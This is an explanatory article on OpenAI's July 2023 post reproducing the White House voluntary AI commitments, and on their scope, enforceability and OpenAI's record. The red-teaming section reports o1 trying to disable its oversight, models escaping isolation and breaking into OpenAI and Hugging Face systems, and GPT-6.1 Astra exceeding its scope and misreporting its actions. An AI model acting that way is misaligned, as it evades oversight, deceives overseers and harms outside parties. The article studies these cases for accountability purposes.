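# OpenAI's "Moving AI governance forward" and the July 2023 White House voluntary commitments

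## How the commitments came about and what OpenAI said about them

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence (AI) that seven American companies made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to the commitments after eleven weeks of talks, which began with four of the seven. Congress had passed no law on the most capable AI systems at the time. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, published the full text on its website the same day under the title "Moving AI governance forward", with a few short introductory paragraphs of its own.

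### From GPT-4 to the May meeting

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model that could write, reason and code, in March 2023. GPT-4 was then the leading frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still ranked it as the best general-purpose system in late July.

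The White House gave Bruce Reed, its deputy chief of staff for policy, the job of devising an AI strategy. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile of Reed from November 2023, describes his meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit. They warned Reed that the new tools would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and copy a human voice from three seconds of speech, and said that society had already lost its first battle with AI, over social media. Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, drew the same lesson when he told Axios (2023) that government had to move fast and could not chase the technology.

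On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden also dropped by. According to the White House (2023) readout, the discussion focused on three needs: more openness from companies about their systems, a way to evaluate and verify the safety of those systems, and protection of the systems from malicious actors. The July commitments covered all three. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) told the companies that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and raised the possibility of new regulation and legislation.

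### What OpenAI was asking for

OpenAI was also asking for regulation during these weeks. Later in May, Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, told a Judiciary subcommittee that regulation of AI was "essential". He proposed that the government consider requiring licensing or registration to develop and release models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities", with the models tested before release and the results published. He also wrote that OpenAI looked forward to working with the administration "to announce meaningful steps", so he already expected some kind of joint announcement.

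On 22 May Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), arguing that AI far beyond human ability would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of such a regime voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into force. They wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold, and judged the risks of 2023's systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies.

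The clearest forerunner of the July text is OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), which the company sent on 12 June to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully implemented", and named pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and trust and safety as suitable subjects. It also backed registration and licensing for "future generations" of the most capable foundation models. Foundation models learn from a large body of data and can then do many different tasks. OpenAI suggested that a developer might need a licence to create a model likely to prove more capable than those already shown to be safe, and that the government could enforce this requirement through the companies that supply computing power.

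In early July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a longer case for binding rules on such models. Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers. By the time of the White House announcement, OpenAI had publicly supported voluntary commitments for the present and licences for more powerful models in the future.

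### Who wrote the text

According to the Politico profile, the White House ended the May meeting by telling the four companies to come back in a month with ideas for the rules that should govern their industry. In FedScoop's *Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI 'homework' from White House helped speed pace*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, speaking at the World Economic Forum in January 2024, recalls that Microsoft submitted the first draft on a Sunday. He says that Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called on Monday morning to congratulate him on being first. They graded the draft "Incomplete" and told Microsoft to build on it.

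Reed's office then worked with the companies to put together a document of what they might agree to. On 9 June Zients said in a podcast interview that the leading corporations were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). The companies also asked for and got a second meeting on cybersecurity threats. Former President Barack Obama helped prepare for the companies' agreement, according to an NBC News story that TheBlaze relayed.

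So the companies supplied the initial material, officials pressed for more, and the final list was limited to what the companies would accept. Smith has an interest in portraying the process as quick and cooperative, but his account is consistent with the Politico profile, which drew on interviews with Reed. Neither account identifies which company was behind any particular clause, and neither covers OpenAI's own submissions to the process.

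The commitments about particular models may have been narrowed shortly before they were announced. The day before the announcement, Gulf News carried a report on a draft that, in the reporter's summary, covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones. The final scope clause limits these commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market. If the reporter's summary was accurate rather than a loose paraphrase, the last revision excluded GPT-4 and its rivals.

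Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) includes two critics' objections to the companies' role in the process. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that executives should join the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such rules to their own benefit while newcomers had no say. The administration also listened to people outside the companies. Biden met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups on 20 June, according to press reports collected by The American Presidency Project, and Harris met labour, consumer and civil rights leaders in July. Both meetings took place after the companies had started work on the text in May.

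### The eight commitments

The text groups the commitments under three headings. Safety comes first:

1. The companies commit to red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Company staff do this work (internal red-teaming) and so do outsiders (external red-teaming), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
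2. They will work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. To do so they will set up or join a forum, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum.

Two commitments concern security:

3. The companies will invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, so the companies promise to limit access to staff who need it, to watch for insider threats and to store the weights securely.
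4. They will give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws, through prizes, contests or a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for such reports.

The remaining four come under trust:

5. The companies will develop ways for users to tell that audio or visual content is AI-made. The two main methods are provenance data, a record attached to the file, and a watermark, a signal embedded in the content itself. They will also build tools to check whether a given piece of content came from their own systems.
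6. They will publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, its limits, its proper and improper uses and the results of safety tests. OpenAI calls its version a system card.
7. They will give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. They will develop and deploy frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and will support education and training so that students and workers can benefit.

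At least four of these commitments described things OpenAI already did. Altman had told the Senate in May that the company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, brought in outside experts to red-team it, and let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examine whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. He had also described controls against insider threats and model theft, and a bug bounty opened in April. The June comment listed system cards for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Under the commitments, OpenAI would continue these practices for stronger models and under more commercial pressure, and in some cases do them more thoroughly. It had more left to build to meet its promise to mark AI-made audio and images.

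### OpenAI's own paragraphs

OpenAI's own text in the post is three short paragraphs long. In the first, OpenAI presents the commitments as a way to "reinforce" the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI technology and its own services. It calls the process, "coordinated by the White House", "an important step in advancing meaningful and effective AI governance" in the United States and around the world.

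In the second paragraph, OpenAI says it will continue to pilot and refine governance practices for "highly capable foundation models like the ones that we produce", and continue to invest in research that can inform regulation, such as techniques for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI attached no date, budget or measure to either plan, so anyone checking whether it kept its commitments has to work from the White House text.

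The third is a statement by Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs and chief representative to governments. *Time* magazine later predicted that any AI rules that emerged in the next few years would probably show her influence, a remark the World Economic Forum (2024) repeated when introducing her on a podcast. Makanju noted that policymakers around the world were considering new laws for highly capable systems, and added, "Today's commitments contribute specific and concrete practices to that ongoing discussion." On this view, companies work out which practices are feasible, and legislators draw on them when writing laws.

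None of the three paragraphs mentions licensing, which Altman had asked for in May and OpenAI had requested again in June. The July post mentions laws only as something that policymakers "are considering". O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that Microsoft's Smith published a blog post with pledges beyond the shared list, including support for a "licensing regime for highly capable models". The White House text expressly allowed companies to make additional pledges, but OpenAI made none. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind, since the post was short and the June comment still stood. But OpenAI did present the commitments to its readers without licensing, the binding half of its own proposal.

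### The White House's version

The administration presented the same document as something it had won from the companies. In the headline of its fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it said that it "secures" the commitments, and in the next lines it promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) spoke of the companies' obligations and duties and said that they would implement the commitments immediately. He called the commitments "a promising step" and added that managing the risk would "require some new laws, regulations, and oversight".

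Biden's staff were blunter. Zients told Axios that legislation was necessary to bring experts into government, give regulators authority over the companies and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Reed said that government would have to do "a lot more", and he thought the companies knew this. Zients promised NPR that the White House would use every federal lever to enforce the commitments, but NPR found no exact outline of how it could hold a company to account.

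OpenAI and the White House agreed that the commitments were provisional, and under the text they lapse once regulation covers the same issues. They differed over what should follow. Biden and his aides said that laws were needed and that they would seek them, whereas OpenAI wrote that it was contributing to a discussion.

The fact sheet also made the promises look broader than they were. It mentioned testing "AI systems before their release" and letting users know "when content is AI generated", but left out that the full text limits the first promise to future, stronger models and the second to audio and visual content. Some of the press followed the fact sheet. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that the marking of AI-made content would extend to text. The CNAS researchers read both documents and noticed both limits. OpenAI served its readers better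 by printing the full text, including the scope clause, and linking to the fact sheet.

### Later signatories

The day before the announcement, White House officials said that other companies were welcome to join. Eight did so on 12 September 2023. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Tim Fist, one of the CNAS researchers, had already observed that the first seven included most of the organisations with the skill and computing power to build frontier models, so the new signatories did little to extend the commitments to more of the strongest models. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the promised executive order.

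## What the text requires, of which models and for how long

The eight companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a slightly different text from the one OpenAI accepted in July. The White House kept the eight headings but rewrote the scope clause, which limits some of the commitments to certain models. If the clause excludes a model, a company cannot break those commitments by how it handles that model.

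### Which models

In the July text, which OpenAI reproduced, commitments about particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives the example of models more powerful than any "currently released", including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead applies these commitments to models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company" that made the commitment.

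Five of the eight commitments (red-teaming, protection of weights, bounties, marking of content and public reports) depend on the scope clause because they refer to models or systems in scope. The other three (information sharing, research on societal risks and work on society's challenges) have applied to OpenAI since July 2023, whatever it released.

The word "current" in the July wording is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and almost every important model since has exceeded it. If it means the day a new model is released, the threshold rises with the industry, and the commitments require tests and reports only for a model more powerful than everyone else's.

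The list of named models favours a fixed bar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), took the commitments to cover "the next generation" of models, which fits that reading. The arguments for a moving bar are that frontiers move by nature, that the named models are only examples, and that the companies expected their promises to last for years. But a moving bar would oddly exempt a company from testing and reporting if its model were slightly less powerful than the leader's, even though the two models would be about equally dangerous.

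The September wording avoids this by comparing each company's models only with its own earlier ones. A likely reason for the change is that companies such as Salesforce and IBM had little prospect of overtaking GPT-4 soon, so under the July clause they would have promised almost nothing about their own models. But the new wording refers to the best model a company has "produced", so a company that keeps a strong model in-house raises the threshold that the models it sells must exceed to be covered. Neither text contains a method for deciding which of two models is "overall" more powerful. The White House also softened some duties in September. The new signatories have to look for weapons or hacking risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they red-team and share information only in ways consistent with their contracts.

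Whether the commitments cover GPT-4.1 depends on how one reads the scope clause in the July 2023 post. OpenAI released the model and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, at first only to developers, according to Willison's *GPT-4.1* (2025). In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Derek Johnson reported that OpenAI published no safety report with the model, although it had done so for earlier fine-tuned models. When CyberScoop asked about OpenAI's policies, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised rules for handling severe risks and to the scope clause. This response implies that OpenAI did not count GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

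If the bar stays at the models of July 2023, OpenAI owed the public a report on GPT-4.1. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. OpenAI's only defense would have been that the release was not "significant", which would have been hard to maintain. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the red-teaming company SplxAI, told CyberScoop that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to its most popular model among businesses, and that he expected it to be widely used.

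If the threshold moves with the industry, the commitments required nothing of OpenAI for GPT-4.1, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had already surpassed it. *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, a DeepLearning.AI news report, covers GPT-4.1 alongside two new OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, released the same week.

The result is less certain under the September wording. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest and most expensive model until then, on coding benchmarks. But coding is only part of "overall" power, and OpenAI had o3 ready by then, so GPT-4.1 was probably out of scope. OpenAI's answer therefore fails only if the bar is fixed. By giving that answer, OpenAI also treated the commitments as still in force almost two years after making them.

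Users did miss useful information because there was no report. SplxAI gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same instructions for a financial-adviser chatbot, including eleven security rules, and ran more than 1,000 simulated test cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times more likely to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The comparison favoured GPT-4o because SplxAI had written the instructions for that model, and GPT-4.1's results improved after staff spent four to five hours on a new set. Even so, a business about to switch models would have wanted to know this and would have looked for it in a system card.

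### Which duties

In some of the commitments, the companies promise a specific act that they either carry out or don't. In others they promise only effort, and in a few they state an aim so general that almost any conduct would satisfy it.

| Commitment | Checkable acts | Efforts | General aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Red-team major releases, partly with independent experts; disclose the procedures | Advance research on testing and model safety | – |
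| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum | "Work toward" sharing; engage with governments "as appropriate" | – |
| 3. Model weights | Limit access; set up insider-threat detection; store weights securely | "Invest in" cybersecurity | – |
| 4. Reporting of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or extend an existing bug bounty | – | – |
| 5. Marking of content | Mark audio and visual content; build a tool that recognises the company's own output | Work with industry on a shared technical framework | – |
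| 6. Public reports | Publish a report with each significant new model | – | – |
| 7. Societal risks | – | Advance safety research | Empower trust and safety teams; "protecting children" |
| 8. Society's challenges | – | Support research, training and public education | Help meet "society's greatest challenges" |

Outsiders can check the reports and the bounties most easily, since both are public. The commitments on model weights are just as definite, but only people inside the company can see who has access.

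A commitment's heading may not show how strong the commitment is. The one on model weights opens with the soft phrase "invest in", but its details contain firm duties. The details of the one on information sharing add only one firm duty, which is to establish or join a forum. That forum "can facilitate" sharing, so a company that joins and then shares nothing has arguably complied.

Even where the text specifies an action, the companies mostly set their own standard for it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, found no common tests or benchmarks for red-teaming, no precise standard for watermarks and no rule on how detailed the reports must be. The companies promise to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself. The marking duty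 covers only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking system. There is no deadline for developing one, so a company can delay the duty by taking longer. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, concluded that the wording gives no criteria clear enough to decide whether a company had met them, and had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies.

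The commitments omit some subjects altogether. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, observed that the marking duty does not cover written disinformation. They could not tell whether the reason was political or the technical difficulty of watermarking text. They also found no rule on when a company may publish its models' weights for anyone to download and modify. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models while most of the other companies had not, and the seven evidently disagreed about it. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, noted that the companies had promised nothing about their training data.

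A company has to red-team a model and publish the results, but no result, however bad, obliges it to delay or cancel the launch. For safety, this is the most serious omission. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the company doesn't even have to brief senior managers on the results before the launch, or let outside experts test the final version instead of an earlier one. The red-teaming and reporting duties apply only to public releases, so they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

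### Until when

The companies "intend" the commitments to last until there are regulations "covering substantially the same issues". They didn't specify who decides when that has happened, whether state law counts, or whether a law on one subject ends only the matching commitment or all eight.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first candidate to replace the commitments. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report red-teaming results to the government. The Commerce Department later proposed making these reports quarterly. The order turned part of a voluntary practice into a legal duty but left most of the commitments untouched. A year later, Andrews wrote in *The White House AI executive order* that much of the order consisted of guidance for federal agencies and had little effect on private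 companies. The administration evidently did not think the order had replaced the commitments, since it later accepted Apple as a signatory. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments.

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in September 2025, comes closer to the commitments. That December, Anthropic published a framework for complying with it and other legal requirements. The framework covers how Anthropic assesses risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, protects model weights, and responds to safety incidents. It overlaps with the commitments on red-teaming and weights, but does not cover bounties for reporting vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated images, research on bias, or work on society's challenges. Anthropic kept its older safety policy as a voluntary statement of best practice that may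 go beyond the law.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to Andrews, members introduced more than 120 AI bills in 2024, and few got out of committee. According to Tech Policy Press, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a White House-backed measure against state AI laws. That left room for laws like SB 53. Swenson (*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 12 November 2026) reported that Congress had still not regulated AI, though the Democrats' midterm victory might change that. So most or all of the commitments were still in force in late 2026. SB 53 may have superseded one or two, if a state law counts and the commitments can lapse individually.

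Several signatories said after Trump's election that their commitments had not changed. But in early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its Transparency Hub, the web page where it tracks its voluntary promises. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he added, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic had restored the commitments by the August 2025 edition of the hub, which listed them fourth among eight sets of pledges. In that edition Anthropic matched its practices to other pledges, such as the G7 code of conduct, but not to the 2023 White House commitments.

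The text contains no procedure for withdrawing from the commitments. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote about a different OpenAI pledge, on testing fine-tuned models. He said it is better for a company to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off.

### What follows a breach

Nobody monitors the commitments, and the text sets no penalty for breaking them. The Associated Press pointed out on the day of the announcement that the companies had not specified who would audit the technology or hold them accountable (carried in Fortune, 2023).

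Lawyers soon suggested that the commitments might be enforced another way, under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices and which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used against companies that broke public promises. Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility briefly, and Kelley Drye made the full case. Senior people from the seven companies had affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies, including OpenAI, had repeated them on their own websites. It did not matter that the promises were voluntary, because the FTC had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two optional programmes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. Vague drafting would not necessarily protect a company either, because the FTC considers the overall impression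 on an ordinary consumer. Kelley Drye thought the promises to test models and report their capabilities were definite enough to enforce at once, and added that the states have almost identical powers.

The argument has merit, but the precedents are easier cases. Whether a company complied with a data-transfer programme is a fairly narrow question of fact, but OpenAI could respond to a complaint about GPT-4.1 by pointing to the scope clause. Most of the FTC's privacy cases also ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye conceded, so they offer little guidance on what a court would decide.

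The FTC later endorsed the general principle in a warning mainly about privacy. It told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. It does not appear to have brought any case over the 2023 commitments. Its AI cases under Biden dealt with matters such as exaggerated claims about what a product could do. Mondaq reports that the agency has since largely stopped enforcement against AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under Trump, has argued that the agency lacks the authority to regulate AI. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on deception by AI companies, but Inside Privacy describes its target as systems that secretly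 pursue aims their users would not expect, which is different from breaking safety promises.

The states have been more willing to sue. On 1 June 2026, Florida filed what its attorney general called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). One count in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing, and the state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. This is close to Kelley Drye's theory, because the deception claim rests on a public assurance about testing. The allegations are still unproven. In November 2026, four advocacy groups went further. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in San Francisco, asks a judge to stop OpenAI and four other developers from developing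 or deploying any new models, which is far more than the companies promised in 2023.

### The argument over voluntary promises

Many of these weaknesses were clear in the week of the announcement. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023) called the commitments welcome but "vague or incomplete when it comes to accountability, enforcement, and timelines". They wanted target dates, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. They also objected that companies would consult civil society only at their own discretion. They warned that without such changes the commitments might be "little more than a self-governance thought experiment".

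The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some doubted the companies had given anything up, because the companies already red-teamed their models and published some information about them, and it was unclear whether they would now publish more than suited them. This objection has force for OpenAI, which had already taken many of the listed steps for GPT-4. If OpenAI only continued those practices, an assessor could learn little from its compliance about whether the commitments changed anything.

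Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, disagreed, telling reporters that letting red-teamers try to break a company's models and then sharing the methods with rival developers was "a pretty significant commitment" (Claims Journal, 2023). It would have been, but in the text the companies agree only to join a forum that can facilitate sharing.

The better defence of the commitments was that they were quick and flexible. The White House had a list within eleven weeks, and legislation would have taken far longer. Wang and colleagues criticise how the commitments turned out, but grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and work to one standard across countries. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the list might serve as a framework for later government action, and Makanju had made much the same case for OpenAI. On this view,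 the commitments were a trial run for rules, and their loose wording was tolerable because it was temporary.

That defence depended on the rules being introduced. Ee and O'Brien wrote that the commitments could become either "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, insisted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that Congress and regulators had to set enforceable limits. Paul Scharre of CNAS called the commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. VentureBeat reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, planned at least nine expert forums that autumn to prepare for legislation.

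No federal law followed the commitments, but the commitments alone don't explain why. The administration later issued its executive order, Congress also failed to pass the privacy law Biden wanted, and California legislated despite the voluntary commitments. The commitments did lead to a binding federal duty to report red-teaming results to the government, which lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked the order.

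## Checking OpenAI's record against each commitment

Because nobody monitors the commitments, most of the evidence on whether OpenAI kept them comes from OpenAI, and the rest from outside testers, former staff and the press. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies agreed to publish information under only one commitment, the one on public reports. So if OpenAI has published little about its security, for example, that doesn't prove it did nothing. The scope clause matters less here than it did for GPT-4.1, since OpenAI's main releases were clearly stronger than the models of July 2023.

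### Red-teaming

OpenAI kept this commitment if it tested each major model for the listed dangers and brought in independent experts. In September 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside specialists to consult during a model's development. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, includes tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In one test, o1 tried to switch off its oversight in 5% of runs.

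OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was worse. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of the model in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. The system card partly supports OpenAI, since more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on GPT-4o between March and June. But Apollo and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model only after the text version was public. The commitments set no minimum time for testing and don't explicitly require it to come before release, so this was bad practice but probably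 not a breach.

Testing time was short again in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini than with o1, and thought more effort would have brought out higher performance. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that outside assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final candidates for launch. This goes beyond the commitments, which don't specify which version outside testers must see.

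OpenAI's tests don't cover all the listed dangers equally well. The commitments call for "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical risks and will keep researching how nuclear and radiological threats might arise. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but this is a weaker justification for radiological weapons, which don't require a working nuclear bomb. OpenAI has also changed its position on manipulation, which the commitments don't mention by name. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The 2026 framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a category again,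 though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test for such skills, but the commitments include nothing about containing a model during the test.

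On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The commitments did not require this. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's testing can affect its decisions, although OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard the model had to meet. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but objected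 that a private business should not be deciding alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product.

Earlier that month Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such access: testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. They have different jobs:

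- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
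- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

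According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it breaks Altman's pledge. It doesn't break the 2023 commitments, which never gave outsiders a right to examine training or internal use.

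### Information sharing

OpenAI met the one firm duty in the information-sharing commitment by co-founding the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members keep these exchanges confidential, so it is hard to tell what they have shared.

The clearest public example of sharing between companies involved only OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published what they found. VentureBeat reports that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that companies benefit from exchanging information about such tests because no single team can explore all the useful designs.

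OpenAI has also shared its models with the government. In August 2024 it agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested o1 before its launch that December. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but the work continued. In September 2025, OpenAI said the center had found two flaws in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The commitment was meant to encourage this kind of cooperation.

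By 2026 the public could see less. The AI Now Institute, a research group, reported that the White House had discussed a voluntary review of models before release with OpenAI and other companies, and that only the participating companies would know the details. OpenAI may be sharing more with the government than before, but outsiders can't check whether it is. OpenAI has also promised in a policy statement to develop standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support".

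### Model weights

In June 2024 OpenAI published an account of its research infrastructure that said access to sensitive weights needed more than one person's approval and outgoing network traffic was restricted. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists encryption, continuous monitoring and detailed access logs. OpenAI says in the same document that it screens and trains employees and contractors and watches for unusual activity inside the company. This is the clearest public evidence of the insider threat programme OpenAI promised in 2023, and it appeared almost three years later.

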